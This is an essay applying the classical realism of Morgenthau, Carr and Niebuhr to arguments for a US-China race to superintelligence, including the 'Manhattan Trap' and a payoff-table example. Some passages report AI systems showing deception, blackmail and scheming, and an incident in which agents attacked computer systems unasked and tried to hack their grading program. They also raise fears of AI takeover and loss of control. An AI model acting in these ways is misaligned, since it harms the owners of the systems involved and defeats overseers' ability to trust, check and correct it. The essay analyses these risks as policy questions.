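# Classical realism in international relations and the AI race

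## What Morgenthau, Carr and Niebuhr taught

Classical realism is a school of thought about relations between states. Its members hold that political conflict comes from human nature and that policy must rest on prudent judgement rather than a formula. Three writers of the mid-twentieth century supplied most of its ideas. Hans Morgenthau (1904–1980) was a German lawyer who fled Europe and became a leading theorist of international politics at the University of Chicago. E. H. Carr (1892–1982) was a British diplomat turned historian, and Reinhold Niebuhr (1892–1971) was an American Protestant theologian who had been a pastor in Detroit. All three wrote against the hope, common after the First World War, that law, trade and education would make power politics obsolete.

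Morgenthau never used the name "classical realism". Lebow (2024), in *What is Classical Realism?*, believes that he himself, not Morgenthau, coined it around the turn of the century, for a tradition he traces to the Greek historian Thucydides. Few of the people who now argue over whether the United States must beat China to advanced AI cite Morgenthau, Carr or Niebuhr, though they often disagree about the same questions: why great powers compete, and how far a government should trust its own good intentions.

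### Morgenthau's two roots of conflict

In *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946), Morgenthau described a civilization that trusted science to solve its social problems and despaired whenever science failed. *The limits of power* (Zambernardi, 2020) identifies one of his targets as the "method of the single cause", which holds that if bad borders cause war, experts should draw scientific ones, and if tariffs cause it, free trade will bring peace. Morgenthau replied that history had already refuted these cures, and he looked for the source of the problem in people.

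Morgenthau found two sources of conflict. One is selfishness. People want food, shelter and safety, and there may not be enough for everyone, so conflict can arise even when nobody is wicked. Schütt (2009), in *Political realism, Freud, and human nature in international relations*, stresses that Morgenthau meant the wish to stay alive, not a taste for luxury. Such wants can be satisfied, as hunger is by eating, so real abundance would remove much of the conflict.

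The other source is the *animus dominandi*, Morgenthau's Latin term for the human desire to dominate others for its own sake. Rösch (2014), in *Pouvoir, Puissance, and Politics*, builds on Morgenthau's remark that this desire concerns a man's "position among his fellows once his survival has been secured". Abundance therefore does not remove it. The desire also has no natural limit. Morgenthau thought that only a ruler with every other human being beneath him, and nobody above or beside him, could satisfy it, and such a ruler would have become like God. His examples of people who came close but failed include Faust, Don Juan, Alexander the Great and Napoleon.

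Morgenthau had to explain how ordinary people's desire to dominate others shapes foreign policy. In Schütt's reconstruction of his argument, society forbids its members to dominate one another freely. They divert part of the urge into examinations, sport and clubs, but much of it stays frustrated. The rules are weaker abroad, so citizens identify with their government and enjoy its power over foreigners as though it were their own. Morgenthau argued that modern foreign policy had become so ferocious because insecure and isolated people, especially in the lower strata of Western societies, had more frustration to make up for.

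Schütt traces the whole scheme to Sigmund Freud. In an unpublished manuscript of 1930, Morgenthau distinguished an instinct of self-preservation from an instinct of self-assertion and compared them to hunger and love, the pair from which Freud had started. In a 1962 essay he still called the search for power a failed search for love, because both draw people into relationships, love by mutual consent and power by imposition. Morgenthau later said that he had dropped Freud as too reductive, but the evidence for the early debt is good. Rösch compares the same passages and adds that library tickets suggest Morgenthau studied Freud closely at the time. Freud's influence on the later books is more of an inference, since *Politics Among Nations*, Morgenthau's 1948 textbook, never openly refers to him. If Schütt is right, the drive for power belongs to creatures that need relationships with others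 and cannot get enough of them by consent.

Rösch argues that Morgenthau had two concepts of power. In his French writings Morgenthau called them *pouvoir*, the ability to dominate others, and *puissance*, the capacity of people to act together for a common good. The English word "power" covers both, which may be why he rarely separated them for American readers. In Rösch's reading, Morgenthau wrote so much about domination because he saw so much of it in an age of nation states, but he wanted the cooperative kind of power. This is close to his friend Hannah Arendt's idea of power as something that belongs to a group and lasts only while the group holds together. Rösch relies heavily on manuscripts and letters, and he concedes that Morgenthau's notion of the good life at which *puissance* aims is unclear. Still, his account makes it hard to see Morgenthau as an admirer of domination.

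### Interest, prudence and the moral law

Morgenthau's guide to policy was the national interest, meaning what a state needs for its security and standing, rather than limitless desire, which would be a poor guide. In *Six Principles of Political Realism*, which opens the later editions of his textbook, Morgenthau (1978) assumes that statesmen think and act in terms of interest "defined as power". An observer who shares this assumption can imagine being in a statesman's position, work out which options were rational, and test that guess against what the statesman did.

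The assumption also keeps the observer from judging a policy by the motives behind it. Morgenthau argued that Neville Chamberlain wanted peace and happiness for everyone, yet his appeasement of Hitler helped to make the Second World War inevitable. Winston Churchill, he thought, had narrower motives but a better policy. Morgenthau knew that governments often act irrationally. He compared his theory to a painted portrait, which leaves out much that a photograph would show in order to bring out the sitter's character. He also thought that a nation's interest could include any goal that nations have ever pursued, and he expected the nation state itself to disappear in time.

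Guzzini (2020), in *Embrace IR Anxieties*, argues that Morgenthau's theory is weak where it connects the drive for power to interest. Morgenthau treats power first as an innate desire and then as the means to every other end, since a state without power can secure neither life nor freedom. Guzzini complains that Morgenthau moves from one to the other and asserts that power comes first without deriving it. Guzzini also recalls an objection by the French theorist Raymond Aron, that power does not work like money. A sum of money buys the same goods whoever holds it, but a threat that moves one government may not move another, so "maximize power" is too vague to follow. The concept of interest holds up better on the reading of Zambernardi, who thinks Morgenthau designed it to encourage prudence. Used that way, it disciplines a statesman's thinking but does not determine the right decision.

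Morgenthau defined prudence as "the weighing of the consequences of alternative political actions" and ranked it as the supreme virtue in politics. He thought a private person may say "let justice be done, even if the world perish", but a government may not, because other people would suffer the consequences. This is a moral argument, and it does not license a government to do as it likes. Morgenthau held that politics always involves using people as means, and so always involves some evil. His answer was to choose the lesser evil, which Molloy's *Aristotle, Epicurus, Morgenthau and the Political Ethics of the Lesser Evil* connects with Aristotle and Epicurus.

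Morgenthau held that nations are subject to a moral law, but that no nation may assume its own aspirations are that law. People who quote this principle tend to keep only half of it. Almost all nations are tempted to make that assumption, and Morgenthau thought the temptation dangerous as well as sinful, because a government convinced that God is on its side loses its judgement and may destroy itself in a crusade. His remedy was to think in terms of interest. A statesman who sees every country, including his own, as pursuing its interests can protect his country's interests while respecting those of others. Morgenthau later criticised his own government over Vietnam on these grounds.

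### Carr against the harmony of interests

Carr had come to the same suspicion through economics. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), he attacked the doctrine he called the harmony of interests. Liberal economists had taught that a person who pursues his own gain also serves the community. Their heirs applied this to nations and argued that every country's true interest lies in peace, so whoever disturbs the peace must be foolish or wicked.

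Carr thought the belief in a natural harmony of interests between nations reflected the position of the dominant powers. Everyone may want peace, but a satisfied power wants a peace that preserves the existing order, while a dissatisfied one wants to change that order without having to fight. Free trade suited nineteenth-century Britain, whose manufacturers could outsell their competitors, much better than it suited countries with infant industries. Carr quoted a Yugoslav foreign minister who granted that markets left alone would find an equilibrium, but at the expense of the weakest. In Carr's view, the British who preached harmony were mostly sincere, but had mistaken their own interest for a universal principle.

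Carr then criticised the realists, arguing that someone who treats every ideal as disguised interest can explain events but has no goal to pursue. He wrote that consistent realism lacks four things all effective political thinking needs, namely a finite goal, an emotional appeal, a right of moral judgement and a ground for action. He concluded that sound political thought needs both utopia and reality. In practice, he hoped for "peaceful change", in which satisfied powers make concessions before the others resort to force.

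That hope led him into a serious mistake. In 1939 he presented the Munich agreement, by which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, as the nearest recent approach to peaceful change, and he cut the passage from the 1946 edition. Morgenthau reached the opposite conclusion about the same policy in the verdict on Chamberlain quoted above. Both men distrusted moral slogans and looked to consequences, so a realist temper does not guarantee good judgement. Lebow would not count Carr as a classical realist, because Carr was a Marxist, but Schütt does. Carr's criticism of the harmony of interests stands either way, since it does not depend on any theory of human nature.

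### Niebuhr on pride and irony

Carr showed that powerful nations mistake their interests for principles, and Niebuhr tried to explain why decent people do the same. In *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, whose first volume appeared in 1941, he argued that human beings are anxious because they know they are limited and mortal. They try to escape this awareness by denying their limits. They seek more power than safety requires, treat their partial knowledge as final, or mistake their own standards for God's. Niebuhr called this pride. Gaining power does not calm the anxiety, because people with more power have more to lose.

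In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), Niebuhr argues that nations, classes and races are less able than individuals to check their impulses or to grasp what others need. Individuals sometimes put a neighbour first, but nations hardly ever do, and the virtue of their citizens may even make matters worse. A soldier who gives his life for his country acts unselfishly, but the government uses that unselfishness for the nation's own ends. Morgenthau traced national egoism to frustrated ambition, whereas Niebuhr traces it to loyalty, so his explanation applies even to people with no wish to dominate anybody.

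Mollov (1998) argues that Niebuhr had a significant impact on Morgenthau, who shared his belief that nobody can understand power-seeking without understanding the spiritual forces behind it. Morgenthau's warning against the "sin of pride", in his principle on moral law, supports Mollov's argument. Schütt reads Morgenthau's *animus dominandi*, the desire to dominate, as Freudian and denies that it came from Niebuhr. Both could be right, since Morgenthau could have taken his psychology from Freud and his warning about pride from Niebuhr.

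In *The Irony of American History* (1952), Niebuhr wrote about the United States in particular. He called a situation ironic when a hidden defect in a virtue turns it into a vice, or when strength becomes weakness because of the vanity it encourages. A nation sure of its innocence stops examining what it does, and its trust in its own goodness leads it to do harm. Irony differs from bad luck because the nation is partly responsible, and from tragedy, in which someone knowingly does wrong for the sake of a greater good. People who notice the irony can give up some of their pretensions or cling to them harder. Niebuhr regarded Soviet communism as a great evil and wanted America to resist it, but he thought that facing an opponent worse than itself made it harder for a nation to examine its own conduct.

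### Two safe states

Structural realists think this psychology is unnecessary. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), argue that whatever people are like, states compete because no higher authority can protect them and each must protect itself. When one state arms, others feel less safe and arm too, which is called the security dilemma. Mearsheimer adds that no government can be certain of another's intentions, so a great power does best to become as strong as it can.

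Suppose two states know that neither can ever harm the other. A structural realist no longer has a reason to expect rivalry between them, because structural realism attributes that rivalry to fear. Morgenthau still has a reason, because the *animus dominandi* concerns rank among those whose survival is already secure. The two states may therefore go on competing for followers and prestige, or simply to be first. Schütt argues more generally that removing every worry about security would leave the longing for power almost untouched.

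No such pair of states exists, and Mearsheimer would say that none could, since no one can be certain of a state's future intentions. The case still helps separate fear from ambition as explanations for rivalry, which is hard to do with real events. A frightened government and an ambitious one may build the same missiles, but they should respond differently to reassurance. Inspections and guarantees that removed the fear would end the rivalry if fear were its only cause, but would end only part of it if Morgenthau is right.

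Classical and structural realism are less distinct than structural realists suggest. Schütt quotes Waltz saying that he distrusts dominant power, "whoever may wield it, because it is so easily misused". This is a judgement about people, and Waltz credits Niebuhr, among others, for it.

Waltz raised a strong objection to the older school in *Man, the State, and War* (1959). He argued that human nature is supposed to be constant, while war comes and goes. If human nature caused the war of 1914, it must also have caused the peace of 1910. Schütt concedes that psychology cannot explain why one country attacked its neighbour at a given moment, and claims only that it helps to explain the broad pattern. The absence of a world government is also a constant, although structural realists can point to changes in the distribution of power.

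The better reply to Waltz is that classical realists explained events by more than human nature. Lebow treats leaders, domestic politics and misjudgement as central to the school. His main case is ancient Athens, as Thucydides described it. Under Pericles the city led its allies largely by consent and gave them something in return. His successors ruled by threats, needed constant expansion to keep the allies afraid, and ruined themselves with an expedition to Sicily that the general Nicias had warned against. The city's leaders and the values they appealed to had changed within a generation, while the nature of its people had not. This answers Waltz, but the explanation now rests mostly on history, and the theory predicts rather little. Lebow accepts that classical realists are better at diagnosis than at prognosis.

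Lebow describes the school as an ethical project with a tragic view of life. Other states hold a weak country in check, but a powerful one has to restrain itself, and the tragedy is that its leaders have learned from past victories that they need not. Great powers are therefore likely to be their own worst enemies. The ethics follows from this and is partly practical. Waltz tied a nation's political weight closely to its economy and armed forces, whereas Lebow's classical realists treat influence as a relationship, which takes far fewer resources to sustain through justice than through force. Lebow draws this portrait mainly from Thucydides and Morgenthau, and it fits Carr less well. But it does help explain a turn in Morgenthau's career that would otherwise look odd. By 1958 the theorist of the national interest was calling for a form of political organization beyond the nation state, and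 he thought governments would accept one only when enough of them saw it as in their national interest.

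## The argument for winning the AI race

Many American politicians and technology executives argue that the United States must build advanced AI before China does. They reason that advanced AI may give its first owner decisive power, that China will pursue it whatever the United States does, and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. The advanced AI they have in mind is either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them at nearly all of it.

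Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, named this position "AGI realism" in *Situational Awareness* (2024). It holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. Aschenbrenner used "realism" to claim that he was facing facts about the technology, and he did not take the term from Morgenthau. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the recommendation as a sign of how far the idea of a race has spread in Washington.

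Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has made the case at greater length. He has also written a lot about how dangerous AI could be, so critics of the race cannot answer him just by pointing out its risks.

### Decisive power

Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote this line and describe the conditions under which it would hold. The leap in military capability must be sudden, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one. Superintelligence must also defeat nuclear deterrence, since it is hard to dominate a country that can still destroy an attacker's cities in retaliation.

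In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025, Amodei argued that AI systems can eventually help to make smarter AI systems, so a country with a temporary lead might turn it into a lasting one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in one country and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. A state with nothing comparable would have virtually no chance in a war against them. This "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Amodei grants that these things may prove impossible, but he does not want to rely on that.

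The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. History also gives a reason to doubt a sudden leap. According to ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and mattered more for communication, transport and logistics than for dramatic new weapons. The newsletter acknowledges that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reports that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

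Faster progress in AI models does not by itself produce a stronger army. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that a country which wants AI-driven drones still needs minerals, factories, energy and trained units, and that one country may lead in mathematics while another leads in robotics. He asks which capability a country leads in, by how much and for how long. His complaint resembles Raymond Aron's objection to Morgenthau, that power does not work like money, although Bauschard cites neither man. An early decisive advantage seems more likely in hacking than in drone warfare, since a software attack needs no new factories.

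Structural and classical realists could both accept that AI may bring decisive power, because this is a claim about technology. They would disagree about what people do with the power, and that disagreement affects every later step of the argument.

### Whether China is racing

At a congressional hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight a rogue army of machines. He then warned that China "is making an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, offers firmer evidence of Chinese ambition. It notes that China's 15th Five-Year Plan lists AI as the top "frontier technology", ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy. It also describes Chinese efforts to copy American models by training on their outputs, and to obtain chips that the United States has banned from sale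 to China.

This evidence shows that China wants to be strong in AI, but not that it is racing to superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. They do not see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wanted to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with a commercial interest in it. Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

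The qualification "in public" matters because a government that was racing might hide it. Still, anyone who says China is already racing to superintelligence has the burden of proof, and a line in a five-year plan is not enough evidence.

Amodei makes a version of the claim that requires no such proof. He argues that if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would keep going, because the technology is so valuable and nobody can enforce a halt. This is a structural realist argument, because it depends on the lack of an authority above states and would apply to any two great powers.

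But structural realists rely on the security dilemma, which makes China's conduct depend on America's. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if Americans persuade themselves that a race is on. A structural realist can therefore argue that China will probably race if the United States does, and may not trust an American promise to stop, but it is much harder to argue that China will race whatever the United States does.

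A classical realist could fill this gap. If Chinese leaders want supremacy for its own sake, they will pursue it whatever the United States does. But Morgenthau thought all peoples had this desire, so anyone who borrows the idea must apply it to Americans too. There is some evidence that it applies to them. Donald Trump has announced that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration's stated aim is "global AI dominance". Slogans do not prove a government's motives, but an American who read these in a Chinese document would probably take them as evidence of ambition.

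### Why fear a Chinese lead?

Amodei's answer is mostly about China's form of government. In his essay on export controls, he wrote that Chinese AI companies are beholden to an authoritarian government that has violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad, and that would act with far less restraint if it matched the United States in AI. A year later, he argued that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, that people sometimes refuse, and that machines could remove this limit. China already runs a high-tech surveillance state and has used AI in its repression of the Uyghurs, so he thinks it has the clearest path to a totalitarianism that nobody could overthrow. His company, Anthropic, also argues that democracies must lead in AI, because the leading countries can shape its rules and norms.

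In a September 2026 passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argued that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run risks with AI that American companies were carefully preventing, and that if the AI stayed under control, China could dominate democracies militarily.

The argument from China's form of government is liberal in the sense used in international relations theory, because it explains how a state behaves abroad by how it is governed at home. Structural realists reject this kind of explanation. They would fear any rival's decisive lead, including a democratic rival's, and would expect the Chinese to fear an American lead for the same reason.

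The liberal argument also has a gap, because a government can oppress its own citizens without threatening other countries. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression. He can reply that he also cited China's conduct abroad, and that permanent tyranny over more than a billion people would be terrible even if it never spread beyond China. I find both replies reasonable, but they support different policies.

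Concern for people in China is a reason to deny their government the tools of repression, but the case for American military superiority depends on what China would do to other countries.

Classical realists thought some governments were worse than others, as Niebuhr's opposition to Soviet communism shows. But they expected both sides to want to dominate, and Morgenthau's warning about the moral law applied to every nation. Amodei partly addresses this concern. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of dangers, after the Chinese Communist Party, and also includes AI companies. He would forbid democratic governments to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

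These limits mainly protect a democracy's own citizens. Amodei says much less about protecting foreigners from a democracy that nobody can resist. He wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and hopes that a dominant coalition could contain them. Katzke and Futerman point to an earlier essay in which he hoped that military superiority would lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei may well be sincere when he says that he wants to prevent Chinese military dominance while sharing AI's benefits in science and medicine with everyone, but a Chinese official would still have good reason to read "eternal 1991" as a threat.

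### Staying ahead while slowing down

Amodei does not conclude that America should build AI as fast as it can. The first danger he discusses in *The Adolescence of Technology* is that AI systems might act against human wishes. He reports that they have already shown deception, blackmail and scheming. He rejects the view that they will inevitably seize power, but says there is a real risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. He admits that building AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian states.

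Amodei tries to resolve the tension with export controls. If the United States denies China advanced chips for a few years, democracies gain a buffer that they can use to build AI more carefully. He calls this plan "compatible with a realist view of geopolitics", by which he means that it does not rely on rivals agreeing to hold back. That reasoning is closer to structural realism than to Morgenthau's realism. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because America could give up part of its lead to get safety right.

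By September 2026 Amodei thought it was time to slow down. He cited the faster pace of progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that within 6–12 months such a swarm could take over the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he would keep the export controls.

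According to Bauschard, Amodei also holds that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects, so a twelve-month lead allows up to twelve months of extra caution. The rule is clear, but applying it requires measuring the lead. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, and a government unsure whether its lead is three months or twelve will be tempted to assume three.

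The plan also relies on the leader to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. This would not surprise Lebow's classical realists, who think powerful states learn from past success that they need not restrain themselves. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Either fear or pride would explain such a refusal.

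### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race is self-defeating even if one accepts the premise used to justify it, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They also assume defensive realism, a branch of structural realism in which states want survival and security more than expansion.

If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, China would have to regard an American project to build it as a threat to its existence. China might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. The first condition contradicts the race argument's assumption that states understand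 the stakes. The second would be hard to meet because of the project's size, and the third implies that America might lose.

Even if no war came, the United States would have to control the AI system it had built. A system able to overpower China's armed forces could presumably overpower America's too. A leap in capability sudden enough to make the advantage decisive would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system. If the United States did manage to control it, the few people in charge would have unprecedented power over their fellow citizens, which might end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to defend.

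The danger of a Chinese attack is the least certain of the three. Rendall and colleagues take it seriously, especially because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, but give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over a rival's seemingly harmless computing. They also recall that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Bauschard raises the danger as an objection to Amodei's buffer, because a large American lead might make China think its chance to act is running out.

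Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. If so, inspections could solve the problem, and Katzke and Futerman think they would be practical because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This looks doubtful now that commercial companies are using their AI models to build the next ones. Amodei's objection is more basic, since he sees no way to make a government stop if it wants to continue. Whether he is right depends partly on what that government wants, and Katzke and Futerman assume that it prefers mutual restraint.

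### A worked example

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much depends on that assumption. America and China each choose either to race or to hold back. The first number in each cell is America's payoff and the second is China's.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **America races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a tendency among American policymakers to treat the competition as zero-sum, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. In this game, by contrast, both countries do best when both hold back. Let *p* be the chance that China restrains. America can expect 4*p* from restraint, and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from racing. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, or when *p* exceeds one half. This is a trust dilemma, and inspections that raised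 each side's confidence that the other will hold back above one half would end the race.

Now suppose that America's leaders enjoy dominating others, and that this pleasure raises their payoff from racing alone and winning from 3 to 5. Racing is now worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, which is always 1 more than the 4*p* from restraint, so they will race even if they are certain that China will not. If China's leaders feel the same pleasure, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 1 each although both could have had 4. Even if China's leaders have no wish to dominate anybody, they would expect America to race, and would race as well.

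A government with Morgenthau's *animus dominandi* therefore needs a reason to hold back that does not depend on what its rival does. The danger of AI itself might be one. Suppose that racing brings America a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 20 points, an expected loss of 2. Racing is then worth 4*p* − 1, and restraint is again the better choice at every value of *p*. Any expected loss above 1 has this effect, so even leaders who love power can refuse to race if they believe in the danger.

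But restraint does not protect America from China's mistakes, since a Chinese AI system that escaped control could harm Americans too. Suppose that China is certain to race, and so carelessly that its racing alone carries a 60 per cent chance of the same catastrophe. If America races too, the total chance rises only to 64 per cent, because many of the disasters America might cause would happen anyway. The extra risk loses America 0.8 points, but racing gains it 1 point over letting China race alone, so America does better to race. This is the strongest form of Amodei's worry about Chinese projects, and it depends on China being both determined to race and much more reckless than America. If China would restrain itself, America would still do better to restrain itself too.

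Rendall and colleagues argue that because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, each has a reason to give away what it learns about keeping AI under control. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Amodei likewise hopes that companies will adopt one another's published safety techniques. Both proposals could work without a treaty. But if better techniques cut the expected loss from racing in the example from 2 points to a half, leaders who enjoy domination would find racing worthwhile again, and both countries could end up worse off than when the danger deterred them from racing.

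## Prudence and the case against the race

No government has real numbers to put in a table like that one, because nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is or what a six-month lead would be worth. Classical realists expect leaders to face such choices and to make them by prudence, weighing the likely consequences of each option. Morgenthau, Carr and Niebuhr died long before anyone proposed a race to superintelligence, but an opponent of such a race could take three arguments from their work. The prize may not justify the risk, a nation sure of its own virtue tends to overlook its desire for power, and a new weapon can make old habits of statecraft dangerous.

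### Vietnam, Cuba and the size of the stake

Morgenthau's opposition to the Vietnam War is the best-known case of realist restraint. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Hans Morgenthau and the Power and Perils of Realism* (November 2026), James Lindsay discusses it with David Sacks, a scholar of Asia who has written a new biography of Morgenthau. This is not the David Sacks who invests in technology and advised the Trump White House on AI. Morgenthau did not think Vietnam's future would much affect the regional balance of power, even if the country went communist. After President Lyndon Johnson sent combat troops in 1965, Morgenthau became the war's leading academic opponent.

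Henry Kissinger disagreed with Morgenthau, although both were Jewish refugees from Germany who thought aggression was normal in history and distrusted the American faith in international law. Kissinger criticised the way Johnson fought the Vietnam War but never opposed the war itself. He thought that sending troops had created an American stake in Vietnam, so the United States had to keep fighting until it won. He later expanded the war as national security adviser.

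Morgenthau asked how much Vietnam mattered to the balance of power, and Kissinger asked how much harm a defeat would do once America had committed itself. Applied to AI, Morgenthau's question is what China could do with a six-month lead that it could not do without one. Kissinger's reasoning implies that announcing a race makes losing it more harmful, which is a reason to be careful with such announcements. If a president tells the world that the AI race is decisive and China then wins it, the president will lose prestige whatever the technology turns out to do.

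But Morgenthau opposed the Vietnam War because he thought little was at stake. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm every other country, the stakes would be enormous, and the same reasoning might favour a race. A prudent opponent of the race therefore has to argue about the facts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) offers some evidence that AI has not yet made American power decisive. The United States used AI to help select targets in Iran and struck more than 2,000 in four days. Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz, mostly with threats and a few drones and mines, and when Ferguson wrote in June, the US Navy could not reopen it without unacceptable losses. This counts against strong claims about present-day military AI, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence.

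Morgenthau's judgement was much worse on Cuba. After the missile crisis of 1962, he criticised President Kennedy for agreeing not to intervene there, and argued that America should never have let the Soviet Union turn the island into an outpost. Neither he nor Kennedy knew that the Soviets had placed tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. Lindsay thinks an American attack would probably have led to a nuclear strike on the US base at Guantanamo Bay, and perhaps to a full nuclear exchange. Cuba also turned out to be a much smaller threat than Morgenthau supposed. A government deciding whether to race could likewise overestimate what a rival stands to gain and miss the worst danger of racing, especially since even the companies that build AI systems do not fully understand them.

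The political scientist Kirshner (2023), in *Addressing the China Challenge*, is more specific about what prudence means. He writes as a classical realist about China policy in general, not about AI. He argues mainly against Mearsheimer's claim that China must try to dominate Asia to be safe. Kirshner grants that a country that already dominates its region is very safe, but points out that trying to dominate it is one of the few ways a great power can get itself destroyed. Mearsheimer counts five modern states that tried. Only the United States succeeded, and it had weak neighbours and an ocean on either side.

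Kirshner's distinction also applies to AI. A country that alone had a superintelligence it could control might be very safe, but a country racing to get there would first have to survive the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe, including a Chinese attack and a system nobody can control.

Kirshner expects China to be "boorish, antagonistic, and presumptuous", because rising powers want status and deference as well as security. He still advises the United States to stay out of a contest for military supremacy in Asia, and to keep enough forces and close enough ties there that China's neighbours feel able to resist its pressure. A similar AI policy might focus on protecting American and allied networks from Chinese systems, and give up the aim of being able to overpower China.

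The weak point in Kirshner's argument is his view that great powers are secure partly because they have nuclear weapons. People who want to win the race fear that superintelligence will take that security away. If they are right, survival is at stake, and Kirshner's advice loses much of its basis. Two realists who agree entirely about prudence could disagree about the race because only one of them thinks superintelligence will be able to find nuclear submarines.

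### American virtue and American power

The political scientist Graham Allison coined the phrase "Thucydides Trap" for the danger that a rising power and an established one will stumble into war. Kirshner thinks the real trap is hubris, which led Athens to invade Sicily and could ruin America or China. Niebuhr's idea of irony helps explain how a well-meaning country can succumb to hubris. Americans who want their country to lead in AI often say that it would keep the technology safe and share the benefits, and many are sincere. Niebuhr thought this kind of sincerity made self-examination harder. He wrote in 1952 that Americans found it "almost as difficult as the communists" to believe that anybody could think ill of them.

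Carr would have asked who gains from the claim that American primacy serves everyone, since he thought dominant powers habitually mistook their own interest for a harmony of interests. Ferguson does not cite Carr, but he describes a political action committee to which Carr's question applies well. The committee, Leading the Future, argues that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its backers include a co-founder of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and both have money at stake in how the government regulates AI.

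Ferguson is just as suspicious of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. He calls it a threat to Anthropic's rivals, disguised as altruism. He shows that Anthropic benefits from the project, but not that it acted for that reason. A project can also help both a company and the public. Carr's method is good for finding claims that deserve scrutiny, but it can't show whether they are true.

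Alex de Waal takes the suspicion further in the World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?*, again without citing the classical realists. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he feared that a "bad guy" would get superintelligence first, and named China. De Waal replies that the contest is between rival kleptocrats, not between democracy and authoritarianism. He compares it to the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, in which mutual fear fed the escalation. Niebuhr would probably have accepted the warning about escalation but rejected the moral equivalence, since he condemned both American self-righteousness and Soviet communism in the same book.

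Some religious writers explicitly apply Niebuhr's tradition to AI. *Comparing the Existential Threats* (2024), a paper for the American Academy of Religion, argues that the approach he developed in response to nuclear weapons also offers a framework for AI. It recommends that people acknowledge their limits, act responsibly, and pursue dialogue and international cooperation. Many people who have never read Niebuhr recommend the same things, so it is not obvious what he adds.

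Phillips (2026), in *Christian Realism and Black Boxes of AI-Enabled Warfare*, likens AI to the Urim and Thummim, the oracles through which God spoke in the Book of Exodus, because people may accept information from AI without being able to know where it came from. This fits Niebuhr's view that pride leads people to treat partial knowledge as final. An officer who cannot question a machine's reasoning may make that mistake more easily.

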